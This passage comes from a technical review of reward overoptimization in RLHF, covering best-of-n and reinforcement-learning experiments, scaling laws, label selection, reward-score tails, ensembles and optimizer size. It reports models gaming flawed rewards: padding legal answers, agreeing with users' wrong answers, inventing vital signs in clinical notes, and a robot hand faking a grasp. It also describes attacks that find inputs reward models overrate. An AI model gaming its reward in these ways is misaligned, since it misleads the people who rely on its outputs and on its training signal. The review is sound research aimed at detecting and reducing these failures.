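| Name in the paper | True value as n increases | r(u) at the bottom | r(u) at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | rising | rising |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | rising | falling |
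| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | falling | rising |
| Immediate decline | falls throughout | falling | falling |

They call the theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", although one of the four shapes is steady improvement.

The claim is too strong, because average true value can change direction more than once as n grows, even with a bounded reward. Suppose answers in the bottom half of the ranking are worth 0, the next 49% are worth 1, the next 0.99% are worth 0 and the top 0.01% are worth 1. The average true value of the highest-ranked answer among n draws is 0.49 at n = 1 and climbs to 0.93 at n = 6. It then falls to about 0.05 at n = 460 and rises again to 0.998 at n = 60,000. The proof uses a theorem about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign, but the function it averages changes with n.

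The conclusion holds if r(u) changes direction at most once, since averaging with the weights n·u^(n−1) can't add changes of direction. The single peak in the measured curves is therefore evidence about real reward models, not a mathematical necessity. A developer who sees the true value fall can't be sure that it will keep falling or, if it rises again, that it will keep rising.

To test trained proxies, Khalaf and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues. The gold reward came from a model trained on human preferences, and the proxies had 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, the researchers mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, they could find the best n, but this required a set of answers scored by both the proxy and the gold model. For a proxy that disagrees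 with the gold reward throughout, the best choice is not to use it to select answers.

### Answers that someone can check exactly

Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, don't need a gold model to measure true quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, where the true value is whether the answer is correct. With standard best-of-n against a reward model, average accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, so the decline is not a side effect of using a gold model as the judge. Because accuracy can't go below zero, a formula that falls without limit can describe only part of such a curve.

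In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy was a hand-made formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. The average proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. There is no reason to expect an initial gain in true reward when the proxy is uncorrelated with the goal at the start.

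Accuracy on new questions fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the model gave a properly formatted answer only 11% of the time, down from 90% before training. Its responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, and the prompt asked for the answer on the last line, so the answer was often cut off. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. They had capped the reward for each feature, but the cap on length was at about 308 words, more than fits in 256 tokens.

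The size of this failure depends on how one scores a missing answer. If it counts as wrong, the model loses nearly all its accuracy. During training, Sahoo and Shenk scored a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. On that scale, the model's average on the new questions fell only from about 0.10 to about 0.03, because it was barely better than guessing before.

True quality could drop suddenly when a model judge supplies the reward. In the earlier example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, where the proxy overrates rare bad outputs, the share of bad outputs after training is 2% at β = 1/3, 13% at β = 1/5 and 52% at β = 1/7. True quality does not rise at first, because all good outputs in this example are equally good, and tests at weak optimization would show almost nothing wrong. These figures are calculated from a simplified model, but they show that the gradual decline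 in the measured averages need not hold for every proxy.

### What a gold reward model can't measure

The gold model can also be wrong. On the sponge riddle, it scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", only 0.48, so the recovery in gold reward at n = 30,000 on that question came from a scoring error. Like proxy models, gold models are learned from limited data, so their scores become less trustworthy as optimization produces stranger answers, and the errors could be in either direction.

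Errors that the proxy and the gold model share don't show up at all. Gao and colleagues used the same architecture for both, and they warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. Stiennon and colleagues found one bias that the two models could share. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. If that model served as the gold reward, its bias toward length would count as part of the true goal. A proxy that learned the same bias would look more accurate than it is, and the measured decline in quality would be too small.

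Synthetic labels are also cleaner than human ones. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as better, however small the difference. In the summarization study, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

Human judges solve some of these problems but not all. Labelers in the summarization study preferred the feedback-trained models partly because their summaries were longer. Length explained about a third of those models' advantage over the imitation-trained ones at the largest size. Gao and colleagues also mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. If those human judgments had been the gold reward, the curve would have kept rising even though the hand never grasped the ball.

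## How far do more data and larger reward models postpone the decline?

A developer whose reward model fails too early can train a larger one, collect more human comparisons, or collect comparisons of different answers. Gao and colleagues tested the first two in 2022.

### Size and data in the 2022 experiments

When every proxy was trained on 90,000 comparisons, both constants in the best-of-n formula changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of proxy parameters. In the reinforcement-learning formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), α stayed almost the same across proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew.

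A small fall in β can postpone the decline a lot. If β falls by a quarter, so that α/β rises from 3 to 4, the peak moves from about 55 nats to about 403 and the gain there doubles. But β can't keep falling at the same rate forever. If each tenfold increase in size takes the same amount off β, then β reaches zero at some finite size, and the formula no longer has a decline.

The effect of data was less regular, and Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how α and β change with it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not pass the threshold with much less data than smaller ones, but Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

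Training on more comparisons substantially raised the gold reward after optimization, but extra passes through the same comparisons left it unchanged. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for guessing. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their sizes and how much data they were trained on. Their results support this only weakly. If it is true, a developer could make up for a smaller reward model by training it on more comparisons.

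### How much gain can a set of comparisons support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing law for data. In their model, each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is a suitable answer with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the later prompt. The policy then uses the comparisons to choose an answer, and its KL divergence from a starting policy that doesn't depend on the rewards is at most K.

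They prove that the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain therefore grows like the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. The proof bounds the gain once using K and once using M.

For the KL limit, take any t > 0. A standard inequality states that t times the gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t(V − μ)) under the starting policy. That policy picks without knowing the rewards, so its V is normal and the logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

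gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by this amount gives a KL divergence of K nats from the original.

For the data limit, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. The policy knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Let Z be the amount by which the best suitable labeled response exceeds μ, or zero if none does. The gain is at most E[Z]. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(V − μ)) over the suitable labeled responses,

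e^(t·E[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so E[Z] ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

A policy can come close to this limit. Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, this method can rank 774 responses. When K and M are both large, it guarantees a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. If annotators make random mistakes, the guarantee has the same form, but its constant depends on how noisy they are.

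Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. In best-of-n sampling, K is about log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. A developer with 500 times as many comparisons could then use 500 times as many draws, which would raise K by about 6.2 nats.

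However, the decline that the advice is meant to avoid doesn't occur in their theorem's setting. Their proxy is each response's expected gold reward given the comparisons, the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend for the optimizer's curse. This proxy is right on average about whatever the policy selects, so loosening the KL limit never lowers the gain, which levels off once K exceeds what the data can support. The warning about larger budgets is based on experience with trained reward models, which don't reliably make this correction.

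### Testing the law on reward models

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They then trained each size of proxy on ten datasets, from M = 600 to M = 300,000, and evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

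For each proxy, they ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats) and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted these peaks with a + b·f(M), with free constants a and b, for four choices of f. The table covers the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with exact labels. R² is the share of the variation in the peaks that the fit explains. The last column gives what each formula implies for a 500-fold increase in data, from 300,000 to 150 million comparisons.

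| f(M) | R² | Further rise in the peak, relative to the rise from 600 to 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.77 times |
| log M | 0.990 | 1 time |
| √M | 0.803 | 22 times |
| M | 0.571 | 500 times |

The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't show whether growth follows √log M or log M for this proxy. With exact labels, statistical tests favored √log M for the two larger proxies, although the difference in fit was small. For example, with the KL-penalized optimum in place of best-of-n, R² for the 4-billion-parameter proxy was 0.970 for √log M and 0.963 for log M. For a developer, the choice between the two formulas matters less than the slow growth that both imply.

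Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling √log M again would take 300,000⁴ comparisons, or about 8 × 10²¹. These figures cover only the data-dependent term of the fit, which also includes a free constant a, so the peak itself could have risen by more or less than 40%.

The trend also held with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random, with a probability that depended on the difference between the two answers' gold scores. This reversed 33.6% of the labels, but R² for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy was still 0.951. The test is easier than the 33.6% suggests, because such noise mostly reverses comparisons between answers of similar quality. If an annotator consistently preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn that mistake more thoroughly with more labels.

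The experiment supports the shape of the formula more than the explanation behind it. In the theory, the policy can gain only by choosing labeled responses, but all the test prompts and responses in the experiment were new, so the proxies had to generalize. The larger values of M also came from adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results therefore don't show what happens when a developer collects more comparisons on the same prompts. The gold scores weren't exactly normal either. For all four prompts examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

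The study fits only the height of the peak, not the fall after it or how the best n changes with M. A developer can't use it to predict how much further a larger dataset lets optimization go before true quality returns to baseline. Finding each peak also required gold scores, which a developer would have to replace with human checks. Aouad and colleagues leave human labels and actual policy training to future work.

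Other evidence also suggests that the benefit of scale depends on what the reward model has to judge. *WorldPM* (2025) describes reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 million comparisons from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting deceptive features as size and data increased, but not at judging the subjective preferences of small groups. These tests used fixed answers, so they don't show how well the models stay accurate when answers are optimized against them.

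### Choosing which answers to label

In Aouad and colleagues' theory, rewards are independent across responses, so before any labels are collected, no response is more worth labeling than another. Their experiment also takes all its labels from the starting policy's ordinary outputs. But real reward models make systematic errors, and labeling a well-chosen response can correct many of them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained the same kind of reward model on almost every popular public preference dataset separately, and on all of them combined. None of these models beat one trained on the paper's own curated mixture. The paper concludes that "simply accumulating" preference pairs is not enough. However, it is comparing its own product with rivals, and the comparison doesn't involve optimizing against the models.

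Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study how to choose pairs when the labeling budget is fixed. They assume that a limited set of parameters determines every answer's reward, so a label on one answer also gives information about others. Under this assumption, they prove that the shortfall from the best KL-penalized policy shrinks in proportion to 1/M, because errors in the parameters shrink like 1/√M and the loss near the best policy grows with the square of the error. This doesn't contradict the √log M law, because they keep the KL penalty fixed as the data grow, so the policy approaches a fixed best value rather than one that rises with the optimization pressure.

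The size of the shortfall depends on which pairs annotators compare. It is smallest when the comparisons focus on the differences between answers that most affect the final policy. In simulations, Han and colleagues found that comparing mainly the answers the starting policy gives most often worked badly. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 80,400 pairs from a pool of 160,800. GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers more often when their method had chosen the pairs than when the pairs were chosen arbitrarily. Their theory assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that the pairs cover every difference that matters, so it leaves out errors on differences the labels don't cover.

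### Labeling the outputs that optimization produces

Developers can look for such errors by training in rounds. In each round, they optimize a policy against the reward model, collect new comparisons on its outputs, and retrain the reward model before the next round. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay constant and that k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, which gives an extra gain of β·d·log k. Taken literally, this formula implies that k rounds multiply the peak gain by k, but Gao and colleagues caution that it can hold only up to some number of rounds.

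Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds with a small language model, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 1,000 new comparisons per round. The first policy's gold reward fell below zero at a KL divergence of about 200 nats. The fourth policy's stayed positive even at high KL divergence, including when its reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. That reward model had no more labels than the first one, which suggests that the source of the labels mattered. The number of labels also mattered, since a reward model trained on the comparisons from all four rounds did better still.

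Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original policy worked best. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover, so gains from successive rounds don't necessarily add up. Larger reward models also helped. Proxies with 160 million parameters consistently beat those with 70 million.

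Dandapanthula and colleagues more directly compare ways of choosing which outputs to label. Their method, envelope sampling, described earlier, favors outputs that optimization could make common. They generalize the earlier example, in which a developer could correct only the answers they had labeled, and prove that envelope sampling needs on the order of m·log m labels to find m rare, overrated answers. They also prove that no other way of choosing what to label needs substantially fewer. Labeling ordinary outputs takes about 1/ε times as many labels, where ε is the share of ordinary outputs that are bad.

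They tested this on trivia questions where the user suggests a wrong answer and the model chooses between that answer and the right one. The starting model chose wrongly 3.1% of the time. Optimizing it against a judge instructed to reward agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary outputs, it was still above 33%, but after 256 labels from envelope sampling it was 2.1%. Labeling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling.

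In another experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge rewarded complete notes even when the model had invented vital signs. Dandapanthula and colleagues had another model rewrite the judge's instructions using only eight labeled notes, and then trained the note-writing model against the revised judge. When the eight examples were ordinary notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. With envelope sampling, it fell to 1.0%. The average quality score fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with ordinary notes and rose slightly to 0.658 with envelope sampling. A language model labeled the notes in place of physicians, so the experiment doesn't show that eight labels from real doctors would work as well.

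A simpler approach is to label outputs from a model already optimized against the flawed judge, which amounts to one round of the repeated process. In a shorter training run on clinical notes, this did at least as well as envelope sampling: 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for envelope sampling and 29 for ordinary sampling.

The simpler approach fails when the judge overrates some bad outputs much more than others. In a simulation with four bad outputs, overrated to different degrees, the optimized model mainly produced the most overrated one, so the labels corrected that error and missed the other three. Regret stayed above 3.4 no matter how many labels Dandapanthula and colleagues collected this way, but 64 labels from envelope sampling brought it below 0.2.

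## Do learned reward models have the mild kind of error?

The corrections in those experiments worked because the judges' mistakes followed a pattern. If a reward model's error were normally distributed and independent of quality, it would have no pattern to correct, and harder optimization would waste effort without lowering quality. Researchers have looked for signs of this mild kind of error in the tails of reward scores, in how quality declines, and in the mistakes that several reward models share.

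### Measured tails

Measuring the error X on an answer requires knowing its true quality V, so Kwa and colleagues examined the proxy scores U instead. They chose two open reward models that did reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

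A normal probability plot shows whether scores follow a bell curve. It ranks the scores and plots each against the typical value at that rank in a normal sample of the same size. Normally distributed scores give a straight line, and a heavy upper tail bends the right-hand end upwards. An exponential plot makes the same comparison with an exponential distribution, so a tail thinner than exponential bends that end downwards.

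The Hill estimator looks for a power law. It takes the k highest scores and averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the next score down the list:

H(k) = (1/k) · Σ log(xᵢ/xₖ₊₁), where x₁ is the highest score, x₂ the second highest, and so on.

If P(U > t) falls like t^(−a), H(k) settles near 1/a. With a light tail, H(k) keeps shrinking as k covers a smaller share of the sample. For a standard normal distribution, it falls from about 0.13 for the top 1% to about 0.06 for the top 0.01%.

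The OpenAssistant model's scores for random sequences were approximately normal. So were Starling's scores for Llama's texts, apart from a longer tail of low scores. On those texts, the Hill estimate did not stabilize and the exponential plot bent downwards. Starling's scores for random sequences had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range, which would correspond to a power law of t^(−5). Kwa and colleagues call this result ambiguous and give more weight to the results for Llama's texts, since RLHF starts from a language model rather than random tokens.

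Newer measurements also suggest light tails. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, sampled 5,000 completions for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The full distributions were not quite normal, but the top 20% of scores closely fitted the upper part of a normal curve, with R² of 0.996 and 0.999. Nine more partial answers gave similar plots. Zhang and colleagues also report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially.

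*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) seems to disagree only because it uses "heavy-tailed" differently. It found that some prompts have heavy-tailed rewards and others don't, but it rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1. Scores capped at 1 can't be heavy-tailed in the sense used here.

### How far these measurements reach

All these measurements concern scores, whereas the theorems about average true value concern errors. If the error is independent of quality, the scores are a good guide. Let m be the median of V. Half of all answers have V of at least m, so an error above t produces a score above t + m at least half the time. Therefore

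P(X > t) ≤ 2 · P(U > t + m),

and a light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error.

This argument fails without independence. If a reward model can't detect dangerous medical advice, an answer containing it might have a true value of −1,000 and an ordinary score of 1, which is an error of 1,001. The scores could follow a perfect bell curve even if the errors had a very heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors can be heavy-tailed when scores are light-tailed, but they consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice. In this example, optimization does extra harm only if dangerous advice is more common among high-scoring answers, and you can't tell whether it is from a plot of the scores.

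The samples are also unlikely to contain very rare errors. If an error occurs in one answer in a million, a sample of 16,000 has a 1.6% chance of containing it. A policy could produce that answer 1% of the time with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. If the error raised the answer's score by 100 standard deviations, the average score would rise by one standard deviation, compared with the 0.4 that a normal distribution allows at the same KL divergence. Li and colleagues' close fits don't rule out such errors either, because R² over the top 1,000 scores depends little on the most extreme few.

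The Hill estimator also depends on where zero lies, and the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score from a standard normal distribution lowers the estimate for the top 1% from 0.13 to about 0.03. The estimator is designed to detect power laws, so it can miss other heavy tails. A lognormal error is heavy-tailed enough to return V to its baseline, but its Hill estimate goes to zero in the far tail, as it does for a normal error. The exponential plot is a better check for lognormal errors.

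*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses toxicity scores for text from four language models to show how easily estimates of tail shape can mislead. The study's tail index is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a power law.

- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916.
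- The raw toxicity scores are probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and they gave indexes of 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, which have no maximum, the index fell to between 0 and −0.18.
- Two models appeared to differ at one of five cutoffs, but the estimate was not stable at nearby cutoffs.

Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor checked whether their result was stable across cutoffs. Their scores had no upper limit, so the problem with bounded scores doesn't apply, and Zhou considers their conclusion consistent with the corrected toxicity results. Starling's unsteady estimate of 0.20 on random sequences is the kind that would fail these checks.

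### Searching for the extremes

Because random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, Kwa and colleagues also searched for them with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient. This method, which comes from research on attacking language models, repeatedly changes tokens to raise a score. In runs of 1,000 steps on 133-token sequences, the best sequence scored 2.24 on Starling, while Llama's ordinary output averaged 0.33.

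Suppose a policy copies Llama 99% of the time and produces this sequence the other 1%. Llama gives the sequence a log-probability of −1,339.7, so the KL divergence is approximately

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats.

The average score rises by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. The paper prints 0.02571, which doesn't match its inputs. If scores were normally distributed, the same 13.35 nats could raise the average by about 5.2 standard deviations. This policy therefore raises the reward very inefficiently, the opposite of what the theorem about heavy tails describes.

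The sequence is so improbable because it is close to gibberish. Llama gives it a log-probability of about −10 per token, and a uniform distribution over Llama's 32,000-token vocabulary would give −10.4. The search looked for high scores without trying to keep the text probable, so it provides little evidence about whether the reward model overrates fluent text. Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences and that a stronger search might find larger errors.

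A stronger search has since found large errors in another model. Zhang and colleagues' attack, TOMPA, trains a language model to find token patterns with abnormally high rewards, even if the text is nonsense. They ran it against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, whose scores Li and colleagues had found to be nearly normally distributed. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became fatter than a normal distribution's during training. The Skywork reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

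These findings are compatible, since the first describes answers from an ordinary language model and the second describes answers from a policy trained to exploit the reward model. TOMPA also differs from normal RLHF because the reward model isn't given the prompt and receives the attacker's token IDs directly, even though the two models have different vocabularies. Ordinary training may therefore never reach these errors.

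### What the decline implies about the error

The measured quality curves are evidence about the error that doesn't depend on its far tail. Gao and colleagues point out that if the only problem were normal, independent noise, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy score. It rose and then fell, so either the noise has a different shape or something else is going wrong.

As earlier examples showed, such a decline can come from independent error with a much heavier tail than quality, or from light-tailed error that varies more among poor answers. If quality fell below the baseline, that would rule out independent error, but Gao and colleagues' best-of-n runs mostly stop before that point.

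Kwa and colleagues measured light-tailed scores, so they attribute the decline to dependence between error and quality. They suggest that optimizing for high error may activate features of the reward model that are undesirable by the true standard. Alternatively, they say, better search might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors while open ones don't.

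The second rival explanation has become harder to defend. Hsu and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 1,024, using three language models and four open reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were school and competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, so the answers could be checked automatically. Accuracy typically rose and then fell as n grew. One of the reward models was a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model, apparently the one Kwa and colleagues tested.

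Undiscovered heavy tails are also a poor explanation for these declines. Best-of-1,024 mostly chooses from the top 0.1% or so of ordinary answers, and samples of 5,000 or 16,000 include answers that high. If scores look normal over that range, very rare, enormous errors can't be lowering accuracy at these values of n. The studies used different models and prompts, so this inference isn't certain.

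Independence is also mathematically hard to reconcile with normal scores. Harald Cramér proved that if two independent quantities have an exactly normal sum, each must be normal. So if U were exactly normal and the error X were independent of V, both V and X would be normal, and V would on average rise in a straight line with U. The measured scores are only approximately normal, which constrains V and X much less.

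Dependent error can go unnoticed in the scores. Suppose, for example, that half of a model's answers are right. The scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of wrong answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5.

| Lowest score kept | Share of answers kept | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 100% | 50% |
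| 1 | 38% | 66% |
| 2 | 12% | 64% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.26% | 26% |

A plot of all the scores would show roughly a bell curve with a slightly longer lower tail. Over the range that a few thousand samples cover, the upper tail is thinner than that of a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation. Yet strict selection mostly picks wrong answers, because a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to be overrated by a lot. Plotting the scores of right and wrong answers separately would reveal the problem.

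Gao and colleagues expect that extremal failure causes most of the decline. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the range where longer answers were better. This explanation is compatible with dependent error, because if unfamiliar answers are both worse and overrated, their unfamiliarity makes error and quality dependent.

This explanation fits reinforcement learning better than best-of-n sampling, which only selects among the starting policy's answers. The proxies were trained on up to 180,000 of these answers, about 180 of which would be in the top 0.1% by proxy score. For best-of-n, the problem is therefore more likely to be that the training data contains too few high-scoring answers than that it contains none.

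Their fitted curves also suggest a way to separate the mild error from the rest. Since the proxy score grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and the gold reward's α as regressional failure. They attribute the β term, which bends the curve down, mostly to extremal failure. By this account, learned reward models have both kinds of error, and the mild kind matters most early in optimization.

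### What averaging several reward models removes

Another way to study the error is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If k models have errors with variance σ² and a correlation of c between any two, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (c + (1 − c)/k).

| Correlation between models' errors | Variance left with 5 models | Variance left with unlimited models |
|---|---|---|
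| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 90% |

Averaging reward models removes the errors peculiar to each one and leaves the errors they share. If an ensemble removes nearly all the decline, the harmful errors came mostly from chance differences in training. If the decline persists, the models have learned the same mistakes. The test doesn't show whether errors depend on answer quality, since each model could make different mistakes but still make them mainly on poor answers.

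Bai and colleagues ran a test of this kind with two reward models on Anthropic's assistant. They trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The second model's lower scores showed that it did not share part of the first model's error.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold-model design like that of Gao and colleagues. They combined the scores from an ensemble of reward models cautiously, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. With best-of-n sampling, this practically eliminated overoptimization, even when they mislabeled 25% of the training comparisons. With reinforcement learning, it reduced overoptimization, and combining it with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization.

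Taking the lowest score from several models works very well when their mistakes are independent. If each of five models independently has a 1% chance of overrating a particular bad answer, all five overrate it once in ten billion cases. But if they share the mistake, all five overrate the answer whenever one does, so taking the lowest score doesn't help.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found errors that were harder to remove. Reward models that performed similarly on ordinary data gave very different rewards to the outputs of an optimized policy, which supports the view that much of the error arises outside the training range. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, more so when their members differed in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes.

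The two results differ partly because a gold-model experiment can't detect errors that the proxies share with the gold model. So although Coste and colleagues nearly eliminated overoptimization in their best-of-n runs, their result applies only to errors in copying the gold model.

### Features that reward models overrate together

Length is the best-documented shared bias. The reward model in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization study had this bias. Gao and colleagues report that, in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, optimized policies gave very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Formatting can cause the same problem. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, policies trained for helpfulness increasingly answered in lists, and ensembling didn't prevent this.

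A bias toward agreeing with the user could do more damage. It caused the large rise in wrong trivia answers in the experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues. They built this bias into the judge, so the result shows how much harm it can do but not how common it is.

Whether a shared bias is mild depends on how the feature it rewards relates to quality. Padding a correct answer mostly wastes the reader's time, so a bias towards length may do little harm at first. Agreeing with a mistaken user makes the answer wrong, so a reward model that favours agreement overrates answers most where their quality is lowest. Averaging several reward models does not help if they all learned the bias from the same labels.

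### Which kind of error the evidence favours

The evidence suggests that reward scores have light tails on ordinary answers and that their errors depend on quality. Light tails are fairly well supported for open reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, for answers as rare as one in a few thousand samples. There is little evidence for larger models or rarer answers, and TOMPA shows that some outputs have much higher scores.

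The evidence for dependent error is stronger. Quality declined in experiments with OpenAI's models, with several open models, and on tasks where a program could check the answers. Independent, normally distributed error can't explain any of these declines, and independent, heavy-tailed error fits the measured scores poorly. It is still unclear how much of the dependence comes from unfamiliar answers and how much from biases in the labels.

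The errors of learned reward models are therefore only partly of the mild kind. Under light optimization, they mainly limit the gain on the true goal, as expected from independent noise. Under strong optimization, they reduce performance on the true goal even without a heavy tail, so clipping extreme rewards would not be enough to prevent this.

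## Does a more capable optimizer turn a mild failure into a severe one?

The experiments so far mostly varied the quality of the proxy and how strongly it was optimized. The optimizer's ability also matters, because a more capable model might do better at what the designer wanted, or it might find errors in the proxy that a weaker model never would. Two early studies of model size had different results.

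### Two early findings

Gao and colleagues compared a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to one with 6 billion, optimizing both against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. However, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, gave similar results.

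They had thought a larger policy might overoptimize much sooner. One explanation they offer is that reinforcement learning from a reward model acts like Bayesian updating of the starting policy, so a larger policy only starts with a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from. They caution that they tested only two sizes, and that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. More capable systems might break the trend abruptly.

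In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt saw breaks of this kind in much smaller models. They trained agents in four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies and varied the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

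For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents grew. In four of those, it fell suddenly at a particular size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the traffic simulation described earlier, for example, where the proxy was average speed, smaller agents let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, and only the larger ones learned to block the on-ramp.

Making the agent larger didn't always lower the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane from moving.

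Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left its proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, better information about infections slightly lowered the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The proxy and true rewards usually stayed positively correlated even under the trained agents, so checking the correlation would have missed most of the failures.

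### Why size mattered in one study and not in the other

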